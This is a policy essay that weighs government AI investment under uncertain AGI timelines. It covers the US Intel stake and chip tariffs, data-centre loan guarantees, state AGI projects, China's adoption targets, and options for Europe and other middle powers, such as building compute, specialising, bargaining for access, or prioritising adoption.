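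In August 2025 the Trump administration exchanged grants it had not yet paid to Intel for shares in the company. The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026) reports that the government received 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of Intel, for $8.9 billion. The money came from Intel's CHIPS award and from Secure Enclave, a programme that supports chipmaking for the US government. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, reports that Intel received $5.7 billion at closing and that the two sides dropped the project milestones for that money. Intel was short of cash, so faster payment may have kept some projects going, but the government gave up its best means of making sure the grants produced plants.

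The US government got a warrant to buy up to about 241 million more Intel shares at $20 each if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chipmaking business. The warrant discourages a sale but doesn't oblige Intel to build anything.

The stake has done well as an investment so far. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) values it at about $61 billion at its June peak and $24 billion on 6 November, still 2.7 times the agreed price. Both values include shares that the government doesn't yet own. The government received about 275 million shares at closing, and Intel released about 24 million more in the first nine months of 2026. At the November price of roughly $55, those 299 million shares were worth about $17 billion.

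But a higher share price does not mean more American chips. One new Intel plant in Arizona is running, and the next is not due before 2028.

The Los Angeles Times opinion column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026) objects that officials are poor at picking winners, that a government stake in one company disadvantages its competitors, and that the practice invites corruption. Since taking its stake in Intel, the administration has taken stakes in dozens of other public companies. The way it obtained the Intel stake adds to the worry, because a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company that he couldn't predict the consequences if its board refused, according to notes cited in a shareholder's lawsuit.

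Shares, unlike a grant, let taxpayers gain if the company recovers, which is a fair argument for them. But a government that owns part of Intel also has a reason to set tariffs and award contracts in ways that favour it over other companies building plants in the United States, such as Taiwan's TSMC.

Tariffs could attract plants without grants. In January 2026, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on some advanced chips under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* (2026) lists the narrow performance ranges the tariff covers, which include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X but exclude anything faster. It also lists exemptions for repairs, research, startups, the public sector, and American data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of power demand for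 AI.

Few American buyers of AI chips pay the tariff, but it applies to H200s bound for China because the US government requires them to pass through the United States for testing. The tariff mostly serves to collect the government's 25% share of those sales, and it gives American chipmakers little protection.

The data-centre exemption was still in force in late August, and the government had not published a review, due on 1 July, that could end it (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). The new tariffs that the United States announced in November on countries accused of overproduction exclude chips because Section 232 already covers them (안, 2026, *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*). But a wider chip tariff may follow, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says would spare companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick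 Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

The threat of wider tariffs has already produced large promises of investment. Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026) describes a deal in which Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, with at least $250 billion more in Taiwanese credit guarantees. The promised investment alone is more than six times the CHIPS Act's manufacturing grants. In return, Taiwan gets better treatment under Section 232, tied to verified growth in American capacity. That condition resembles the milestones Intel no longer has to meet, and it is a good reason to expect that at least some of the plants will be built.

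A broad tariff would raise costs immediately, though, while new plants take years to build. With a 25% tariff and no exemptions, a fixed budget would buy a fifth fewer imported chips. A fifth less compute sets a developer back by about a month, according to the formula that converts a compute gap into a lag. That delay is small, but it would come in the late 2020s, before the new plants opened and when extra compute would matter most if AGI were near.

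### What a plant that opens in 2031 is good for

Suppose a government funds a plant in 2027 and it starts producing chips at the beginning of 2031. If AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, there is a 30% chance that the plant will open too late to help anyone build AGI. The illustrative forecast gives the chance of being too late for other opening dates, with the 2033 figure interpolated linearly between those for 2030 and 2035.

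| Production starts at the beginning of | Chance that AGI has already arrived |
|---|---|
| 2029 | 13% |
| 2031 | 30% |
| 2033 | 37% |
| 2036 | 47% |

A two-year delay therefore adds about seven percentage points. Delays are common and can be much longer. Intel first planned to open a plant in Ohio in 2025, but that February it postponed the opening to 2030 or 2031.

The 30% overstates the chance that the money is wasted, because the plant could still protect against the loss of supplies from Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. If a war or blockade has a 2% chance of cutting off those supplies in any given year, the chance that it happens at least once in 20 years of production is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If the plant would then save the economy $50 billion, its expected value as insurance is about $17 billion before discounting. These inputs are invented,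 but under them a subsidy of $8 billion would be good value, and the calculation does not depend on when AGI arrives.

Chip plants outside Taiwan protect against a blockade only if the rest of the supply chain would survive it too. In 2025, advanced processors that TSMC made for Nvidia in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, which joins them to their memory. A government that wants this protection should therefore fund packaging and memory as well as the chip plants, which get most of the attention.

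The plant could also be very valuable after AGI, and more so if AGI comes early. Even if the plant opened too late to help build the first AGI, it could supply chips to run machine workers at a time when demand for those chips far exceeded supply. AI might eventually design better plants, but building them would still take years, and existing plants would earn a great deal in the meantime.

Both reasons are stronger than the argument that American plants will decide who wins a race to AGI. Officials who make that argument should also explain how the plant would open in time to affect the race.

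### Permits, power and loan guarantees

Four companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres, so another billion dollars of public money would hardly change how many they build. The government has more influence through building permits and grid connections.

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand or cost at least $500 million, and to make federal land available for them. The Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, including ones in Idaho and Tennessee. Speeding up permits costs the Treasury little, and a later government can tighten the rules again if AI progress slows.

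But faster permits alone may only move the delay to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power plant completed in 2023 began operating nearly five years after applying to connect to the grid, whereas a data centre can be built in a year or two. A new power plant that applies in 2027 may therefore, like a new chip plant, open too late if AGI arrives in 2030.

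Restarting an old power plant is quicker. In November 2025, the Department of Energy lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to reopen a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Constellation hoped to restart it in 2027, and Microsoft had already agreed to buy its electricity for 20 years. The reactor's 835 megawatts could run almost 600,000 H100 chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. Those chips would provide about a tenth of the compute that ChinaTalk's figures imply for all of China. If AGI never arrived, the reactor could still supply homes and factories.

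A loan guarantee for a data centre is much riskier for taxpayers, because its chips lose their value within a few years. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might back loans for AI chips, but she soon withdrew the suggestion. Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. The idea could easily return if a large developer struggled to repay its debts.

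Suppose a government guarantees $50 billion of loans to data centres whose plans depend on AGI by the end of 2030. If AGI arrives in time, they repay everything. If it doesn't, they still repay half the time, from ordinary AI sales. Otherwise they default, and the lenders recover 40% by selling the buildings and old chips. With a 30% chance of AGI, the chance of a default is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, and the expected loss is:

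0.35 × 60% × $50 billion = $10.5 billion

| Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Expected public loss | Share of the loans |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $6 billion | 12% |
| 30% | $10.5 billion | 21% |
| 10% | $13.5 billion | 27% |

Even someone who holds the early view would have to charge the borrowers a 12% fee to break even. Lending to many different businesses, which is how a bank usually limits such losses, would not help here because all these data centres would fail for the same reason in the same year.

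The guarantee probably wouldn't improve a country's chance of keeping its lead enough to justify the expected cost of $10.5 billion, even if that lead is worth trillions. In the earlier break-even calculation, with a lead worth $5 trillion and an even chance that it lasts, the guarantee would have to raise the chance of keeping the lead by at least 1.4 percentage points. Fifty billion dollars is about 7% of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026, and 7% more compute brings a developer's progress forward by about ten days. Private lenders would probably have paid for some of these data centres anyway.

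A chip plant is the wrong investment for the AGI race if AGI comes early, while a guarantee loses money if AGI comes late. Assuming that AGI is three years away therefore doesn't justify funding both, because that assumption is an argument against the plant.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, issued 32 recommendations. The first asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to the text reproduced in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that the commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every area of thought and would outdo "the sharpest human minds at every task".

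The commission wanted long-term federal contracts for AI and cloud companies, and top defence priority for their supplies. It therefore proposed to fund private laboratories rather than a secret government one. But it gave no specific investment strategy, Tong reported for Reuters in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. A journalist who covers AI called the commission's evidence for a race "threadbare" in the Obsolete Newsletter. If China was not racing to AGI in 2024, an American crash programme would have given it a good reason to start.

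A state AGI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would also be small compared with private spending. The Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The same share today is $120 billion, about a sixth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. In 1942 no private company was building an atomic bomb, so the government had to organise the work itself. A state AGI project would either compete with existing laboratories for chips and researchers or take those laboratories over.

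Money is therefore a weak reason for a state-led project. Security is a better one, since a government could guard a model's parameters from spies more strictly than companies do. A single project could also slow down without the risk of a domestic competitor overtaking it. These advantages are large if a superhuman AI researcher is close and rivals can't easily copy it. If such a researcher is ten years away, the government would have disrupted the most productive laboratories for nothing. If copying is easy, it would have paid for a lead that disappears in months.

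The Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, is instead meant to apply AI to science. Through it, the Department of Energy aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and that companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help. Even if all $7.5 billion were spent in one year, it would be only about 1% of the four companies' planned investment.

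Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow roughly $468 million for related work in three offices, but lawmakers had not agreed on a budget by the end of November. Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, says a lack of funding is limiting it. He disputes reports that his office has diverted money from other research (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

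The mission has produced many projects but few measurable results so far. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* counts more than 5,000 proposals and 297 projects. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, researchers used a Google system to improve scientific software for a supercomputer. MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* quotes one as saying that work that could take months took days, though experts still have to check the code.

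Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7% a year, which would make American research about 15% more productive by late 2027. Nobody has explained how to measure that, and Gil declined to name a single achievement that would count as success. The mission is far too small to matter as a bet on AGI. It is easier to justify as a programme to get scientists using AI, which would be worthwhile no matter how near AGI is.

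### China's adoption targets

The State Council's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) launched "AI Plus", China's current national plan for adopting AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The plan aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and for China to become a "smart society" by 2035.

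Ministries and cities have added their own targets. *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes an October 2026 plan to put AI development tools into more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028. Shanghai has set aside 600 million yuan, about $84 million, for vouchers that cover up to 80% of a small firm's bill for renting AI computing power, according to Tom's Hardware. If every voucher covered the full 80%, the fund would support about $105 million of computing. That is tiny compared with the cost of a chip plant, but firms can use the money within weeks.

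Estimates of how widely Chinese industry uses AI vary greatly by source. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports an official claim from December that AI's penetration rate in key industries has passed 80%. Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026) cites an industry ministry official as saying that just over 30% of larger manufacturers use AI. These figures could both be true if an industry counts as penetrated when a few of its companies use AI, or if "key industries" include banking and software, which adopt early. Neither figure measures how much work the AI does.

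The 2027 target of 70% has a similar problem. The plan's smart devices include phones and computers with AI features, and Chinese companies shipped more than 100 million of those in the first half of 2026. China could come close to the target because people replaced their phones, even if its factories didn't change how they work. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, suggests measuring output per worker in each industry, which would be harder to raise by selling devices.

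China may also have started from behind. The Wire China (2026) reported in February that China's adoption rates were significantly lower than those of the United States and other large markets. Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* cites experts who call the existing uses superficial and expect tight local government budgets to slow the plan. The South China Morning Post reports that planners in Beijing have warned the regions against "blind expansion". The plan is therefore good evidence of what Beijing wants, but it does not yet show that a state can speed up adoption very much.

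The policy has had more visible success abroad. It encourages Chinese companies to publish their models, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that these models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. The committee wants the federal government to help build a competitive American alternative. Without one, an American subsidy for adoption would partly pay for the spread of Chinese models.

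### Whether the frontier or adoption should come first

The case for funding frontier AI before adoption is that self-improving AI could make an early lead permanent and give the leader most of the economic and military gains. On this view, adoption can wait, because a country with AGI could use it to rebuild its companies, while a country with second-rate models might never catch up, even if its companies are well run. Training people to use today's tools could also be a poor investment if those tools are obsolete in two years.

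The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn answer this case in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025). They argue that researchers don't agree on what AGI is, so a race to it has no finish line. They expect AI to improve step by step, like electricity or the combustion engine. The German engineer Nicolaus Otto built a successful modern engine in 1876, but Ford led the early car market because it was better at production. Horowitz and Kahn fear that the United States could keep making the best models and still fall behind countries that use AI better.

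Horowitz and Kahn want the government to train its own staff in AI, replace old computer systems, give university researchers access to computing power, and spend billions of dollars on procurement, especially for the Pentagon. These purchases would also show private companies how to fit AI into a large bureaucracy. Many companies need the help, since industry surveys that Horowitz and Kahn cite found that 88% of AI pilot projects never reach production.

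They wrote in the weeks after GPT-5 disappointed many people, and said that models still had the shallow reasoning of 2022. That claim is hard to maintain after the 2026 scores in research mathematics and unfamiliar games. Their point about memory and learning on the job has held up better.

The paper also shows less conflict over money than its title suggests. It accepts that funding for research, chip plants and power supports both AGI and adoption. Washington has spent little on AGI specifically, and companies fund frontier development. The fixation on AGI probably diverts officials' attention from adoption more than it diverts money, and that loss is real but hard to measure.

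Stronger evidence comes from *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding argues that some countries gained economic power from each industrial revolution because they spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computing, more widely through their economies. The usual explanation is that they led in the newest industries.

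Ding compares three periods. In the first industrial revolution, Britain benefited most because it had many mechanics who could use iron machinery in one trade after another. In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemicals, the most advanced science-based industry of the time. But the United States overtook the other powers because it adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories and trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, many Americans feared Japan, which had taken the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips. The United States stayed ahead, which Ding attributes to its training more software engineers and using computers more widely.

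The German and Japanese cases are the most useful because each country led in a celebrated industry but did not overtake the United States. They suggest funding technical colleges and ordinary engineers before funding another elite laboratory. But three periods are a small sample, and each has other possible explanations. The gains also took decades to appear, so Ding's evidence is most relevant if AGI is distant or changes the economy slowly.

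The best reply is that no past technology has improved itself. People did the research that led to better electric generators and new German dyes. If AI did its own research and the leader kept pulling ahead, none of Ding's cases would be a good guide.

Machine tools and computers are partial precedents for a technology that speeds up its own development. Engineers used machine tools to make more precise machine tools, and they have long used computers to design faster chips. Neither technology gave one country a permanent monopoly. But people still had to do the inventing at every step, and AI could remove that limit. Without a full precedent, history can't rule out a runaway lead, but that isn't evidence that one will happen.

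The weight this reply deserves depends on how close AI is to doing research without people. According to METR, AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but people still make the most important contributions. This use of AI is closer to the precedent of the machine tool than to an AI that invents on its own. If research reached Cotra's parity, where losing the AIs would slow it more than losing the people, Ding's cases would be a much weaker guide.

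A government that can't tell which side is right can still fund the parts of AI adoption that would be useful with either today's models or AGI, such as clean records, modern computer systems and staff who can check an AI's work. A five-year licence for a particular chatbot would be a waste if AGI arrived in 2029, and might be a waste even if it didn't.

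## Choosing a strategy without a frontier laboratory

Most governments have no frontier laboratory to fund. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states mostly buy access to frontier models from foreign companies, and get most of their advanced chips from American ones. Britain hosts Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it. The US government can cut off either supply and can change its terms quickly. In November 2026, for example, it began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries.

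Countries without a frontier laboratory can build their own models and computing capacity, specialise in something that AI producers need, bargain for guaranteed access, or put adoption first. For most of them, the safest plan is probably to put adoption first and keep enough computing capacity at home to run essential services if foreign access is cut off. A frontier model of their own would come too late if AGI arrived in 2029, and keeping one competitive until 2045 would cost far more than any of them has offered to spend.

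### Bearing the risks without the benefits

*The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, describes how heavily other countries depend on the United States and China for AI. The two countries employ 70% of the world's top machine-learning researchers and control 90% of its computing power. Other countries can store oil or ammunition in case a supplier turns hostile, but they can't store access to a closed frontier model, because every question goes through a company that can refuse to answer. A cut-off would do limited damage today, because few hospitals, power grids or armed forces need frontier AI to function, but the damage would grow as they came to depend on it. Open-weight models are a partial exception, since a country can download one and keep it, though it will soon fall behind newer models.

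Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks most countries will by default bear AI's risks and miss most of its benefits (80,000 Hours, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, 2026). Criminals can use AI to attack a country's hospitals even if that country lacks the best models for defending them. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht adds that industries built on remote digital work could disappear. India would be especially exposed because it sells a great deal of this work abroad.

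He expects the gap to widen, partly because followers can't distil the best models if companies stop selling them publicly.

Leicht concedes that a lead of a few months may matter little while factories are slow. Suppose a new material takes 24 months to go from discovery to production, and foreign rivals get the necessary model four months after the leader, roughly the lag he gives for open models. The leader finishes in month 24 and the rivals in month 28. If automation cuts the whole process to two months, the rivals finish in month six, when the leader could be finishing its third version.

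Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that cheaper models limit how much of the benefit the leading companies can keep. MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $1.15 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. Such competition leaves most of the gains with the people who use AI, wherever they live. The argument is persuasive for ordinary office work as long as open models stay only a few months behind. It is less reassuring for cyber defence, where a country may need a model at least as good as the attacker's, and it doesn't help if laboratories stop selling their best models abroad.

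### How prepared Europe is

In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. They think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They reissued the study in May 2026, but its evidence ends in November 2025.

They judged the window from published forecasts and from a check on whether anything was likely to stop progress first, rather than calculating it. One of their sources, a 2023 review by Epoch AI, combined forecasters' judgements into a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 57% by 2050. Formal models gave only 8% and 27%. Newer forecasts, including Metaculus's, gave earlier dates.

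Negele and colleagues checked trends in compute, data and algorithms. Training compute was growing about fivefold a year. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for the same result every eight months, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about 14 a year, close to the 15 they cite. Shortages of power and money might slow this growth. Human-written text is also running out, but reinforcement learning reduces the need for it. They found no single obstacle that would clearly stop progress before AGI.

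The lack of a known obstacle is a good reason to plan for AGI in the 2030s, but it doesn't show that AGI will come by 2040, and both medians in the Epoch AI review are later than that. But the evidence from 2026 favours earlier dates. Negele and colleagues used METR's old doubling time of seven months and expected that by 2031 AI would complete month-long software tasks half the time. If the length of task AI can complete at that rate doubles every four months, starting from 16 hours in March 2026, it would reach a month in spring 2027.

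In the illustrative combined forecast used earlier, AGI has about a 25% chance of arriving between 2031 and 2040, a 30% chance of arriving sooner and a 45% chance of arriving later. A government that planned only for arrival in those years would therefore have about a 75% chance of being unprepared.

| | Europe | Elsewhere | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power | EU about 5% | US about 75%, China 14% | The data cover only 10–20% of AI supercomputers |
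| Where top AI researchers worked in 2022 | 8% in continental Europe, 8% in the UK | Most in the US, 12% in China | The figures are several years old |
| Firms using AI | 13.5% in the EU in 2024 | About 8% in the US in April 2025 | The surveys asked different questions |

Of Europe's disadvantages in AI, the adoption gap is the least certain. A McKinsey survey put Europe only two percentage points behind North America, but data from Anthropic's customers suggested a clear American lead. Europe's shortage of advanced engineers is clearer, with fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each vacancy. Its AI workers are also spread across many small centres. European industry also paid 158% more for electricity than American industry in 2023.

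Negele and colleagues want the president of the European Commission to order an "AGI Preparedness Report" rather than a spending programme. An independent author with technical credibility and high political standing would write it, ideally within six months. It would examine how Europe can profit from AGI while staying sovereign, prepare its institutions for rapid change, and support international stability. Negele and colleagues want the report first mainly because Europe could waste hundreds of billions of euros on data centres if the technology changes.

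Their model is Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, but only 43 of its 383 recommendations had taken full effect a year after it appeared. A preparedness report would cost little and still be useful if AGI came in 2045. If AGI came in 2029, a report finished in mid-2027 would leave about two years to act, but European authorities take four years on average to approve a new data centre. The recommendation therefore works for an early AGI only if governments speed up permits while they wait for the report.

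### Building models and compute at home

| Strategy | Example | Size | If AGI comes in 2029 | If AGI comes in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic models and compute | EU's AI gigafactories | €30 billion, a third of it public | First sites barely open | Chips need replacing several times |
| Supply-chain specialisation | Taiwan's investment deal with the US | $250 billion, plus credit guarantees | Taiwan's plants are still essential | American plants may have replaced some |
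| Guaranteed access | UK–US technology agreement | £31 billion | Useful if the promise survives a crisis | Needs repeated renewal |
| Adoption first | EU's Apply AI Strategy | €1 billion | Too little time for deep changes | Probably pays best |

In July 2026, the European Commission opened bidding for up to seven AI gigafactories, which are large data centres where companies, universities and public bodies could train and run models. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that 18 member states are taking part, and that the Commission expects up to €10 billion of public money to attract at least €20 billion of private investment.

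Most of the public money is not yet certain. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, puts the committed amount at about €1 billion. This equals the most the EU would contribute to the first phase, with up to €100 million for each of four smaller sites and €200 million for each of three larger ones. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have not yet agreed on. Member states are supposed to match the EU's contributions.

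Some potential bidders doubt the business model, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. They say few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also object to having to reserve half the capacity for training, which makes up only about 30% of demand.

The Commission had hoped to select the AI gigafactory sites by the end of 2025. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, regretted the latest delay but hoped projects would start within a year. Bids for the larger sites were due on 12 November 2026, but El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives a new deadline of 30 December.

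The sites are supposed to open within 18 months of signing contracts. If the winners sign in mid-2027, the first sites should open around the end of 2028, without the larger second phase. If AGI arrives in 2029, the sites could run models for European users but would hardly affect who built it. The whole €30 billion is about $34 billion at the exchange rate in the Associated Press's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), or about 5% of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

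If AGI came in 2045 and chips lasted five years, the sites' chips would need replacing about three times before then. The buildings, grid connections and trained staff would last longer, but the public money pays only for the chips.

A serious attempt to reach the frontier would cost far more. In June 2026, Leicht estimated the cost at about $500 billion over four years, rising by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. Ideally, he would share it among the EU, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. These governments would have to fund the model as they would a warplane, without expecting a profit. The project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and its engineers would need American coding agents to keep up, but the US government could withhold both.

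Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen, and in *The Moonshot* calls the present debate about sovereign frontier AI "unserious" and the EU's research subsidies "massively underfunded". Even with the money, a four-year project that began in 2027 would finish in 2031, too late for AGI in 2029. If AGI came in 2045, the partners would have to keep their model competitive for another 14 years, which would cost a further $1.75 trillion at $125 billion a year.

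### Owning something others can't replace

The Dutch company ASML is the clearest example of a supplier that others can't replace, because it alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. The laser in one of these machines has 457,329 parts. South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory, and both South Korea and Japan are strong in robotics and advanced manufacturing. Winter-Levy and Leicht expect such industries to become more valuable as AI improves, because someone still has to test and make whatever the models design. They also mention India's professional services data, but a country can lose its leverage over data as soon as it sells the data.

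Using this leverage against Washington would be hard. ASML relies on American technology and staff, so American export rules apply to it too. A halt to ASML's shipments would also take longer to hurt than a halt to American chip sales. Chipmakers could keep producing with the machines they had, while European data centres would be short of chips from their next order. Refusing to service the machines would hurt sooner, but Negele and colleagues warn that it could break American law and escalate the dispute. The threat is therefore more useful as a deterrent than it would be if carried out, especially if AGI is near.

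Keeping a valuable industry at home can also be difficult when Washington offers better tariff treatment for moving part of it to the United States, as it did to Taiwan. If AGI came in 2029, few of the new American plants would be running, so the United States would still depend on Taiwan. By 2045, it might depend on Taiwan much less. Through its Pax Silica initiative, Washington similarly offers allies access to American technology in return for contributions to the chip supply chain. Countries that accept should try to contribute products and keep the plants and expertise at home.

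Leicht also wants governments to screen foreign takeovers more strictly. A robotics factory that sells for a few billion dollars today could be worth far more once AI can design new products faster than anyone can build them. If AGI is distant, this policy does little harm, although owners may lose some good offers and firms may find it harder to raise foreign money.

### Bargaining for guaranteed access

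Britain has moved closest to the American AI industry. It negotiated a technology agreement with Washington under which American companies would invest £31 billion in British AI infrastructure. But Winter-Levy and Leicht write that the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain in December 2025 over a dispute about food safety standards. A government that relies on such a deal can therefore lose access for reasons unrelated to AI.

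Leicht proposes that countries make contracts with AI companies instead of treaties with Washington. A country would build data centres quickly and rent them to American companies, which would promise to release in that country every model they release in the United States. If Washington later tried to restrict access, the companies would have a reason to lobby against it. This could help in a trade dispute, but a company can't override an export ban. The promise would also cover only released models, so it would be worth little if laboratories kept their best models for their own research as AGI approached.

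The Gulf states have more to offer because they have money and spare electricity. Negele and colleagues describe an agreement under which the United Arab Emirates could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, as many as the EU originally planned for five gigafactories. In return, it must invest in American data centres of similar scale and align its security standards with American ones. Importing the maximum for four years would give it 2 million chips by 2029, two thirds of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs. But American companies have contracted to rent much of the Gulf's new computing power, so the Emirates would not necessarily be able to use the chips it hosts.

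The EU could use access to its 440 million consumers as leverage, because American companies need foreign customers to recover their training costs. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests that middle powers pool such advantages and negotiate for frontier access together. Negotiating would be much cheaper than Leicht's $500 billion project, and failure would show that the coalition was not ready for that project. However, each member would be tempted to accept a separate deal from Washington.

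Unlike most construction, bargaining can produce results before 2029. A deal meant to last until 2045, however, would have to survive five American presidential elections. Malaysia hedges by courting both American and Chinese investment. Over such a long period, this would be useful if American and Chinese systems remained compatible, but Malaysia could lose access to one side if they split into separate blocs.

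### Putting adoption first

The EU's Apply AI Strategy directs €1 billion to AI adoption in 11 sectors and supports small and medium-sized firms through about 250 Digital Innovation Hubs. The €1 billion is a tenth of the public money planned for the gigafactories, and a little over €2 per EU resident. If Ding is right that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology by spreading it widely, the EU should probably devote a larger share of its AI spending to adoption.

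If AGI arrived in 2029, firms would have time to organise their records and train staff, but not to rebuild themselves around AI. If it arrived in 2045, they could first benefit from many years of better tools. Leicht thinks labour markets will also need to become more flexible, so that workers can move to tasks AI does badly. Otherwise, he argues, firms that combine people with AI will lose to almost fully automated ones, and the workers will lose their jobs anyway. He suggests subsidising junior jobs so that young people can still learn a profession.

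Adopting foreign frontier models carries a serious risk, because losing access to them would do more damage with each hospital or tax office that relies on them. Governments can reduce this risk by requiring public systems to work with more than one company's model, and by regularly testing whether those systems still work with a downloaded open-weight model.

### Whether national compute gives independence

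Virkkunen called the gigafactories "key to our technological sovereignty", according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. Yet the Commission has arranged to get their hardware through letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. These letters do not license the companies to export the chips. Buying from a chip designer outside the United States might not avoid American controls, because they also cover most advanced chips made abroad with American technology or equipment.

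A national data centre protects a country from some threats. A foreign cloud company could close a government's account overnight, but chips the government already owns would keep working even if Washington refused to license more. The government could also decide which users get priority and who can see its data.

How long this protection lasts depends on what the chips are used for. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips when Washington stops sales, and 20,000 wear out each year. After two years it has 60,000, which could still run many public services on an existing model. But if the compute used in frontier training grows fivefold a year, a frontier model would by then need 25 times as much. A country that began with just enough chips to train one would have only about 2% of what it needed. A national stock of chips therefore lets a country keep running existing models for a time, but gives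 it almost no independence in building new ones.

The Commission hopes that demand from the gigafactories will eventually lead to AI processors designed and made in Europe. That could make a difference by 2045, but almost certainly not by 2029. Ahmed and Chorev (2026), in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that countries should manage their dependence wisely rather than try to escape it, and point out that even the leading powers rely on others.

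One way to do this is to decide which services must survive a cut-off. Negele and colleagues suggest that the armed forces, intelligence agencies and critical infrastructure probably need full European control, while less sensitive users could rely on foreign suppliers that offer credible guarantees. A government could build enough national compute to supply those essential services with open-weight models it has already tested. That would take far fewer chips than a frontier programme, and it would be useful whether a cut-off came in 2029 or 2045.
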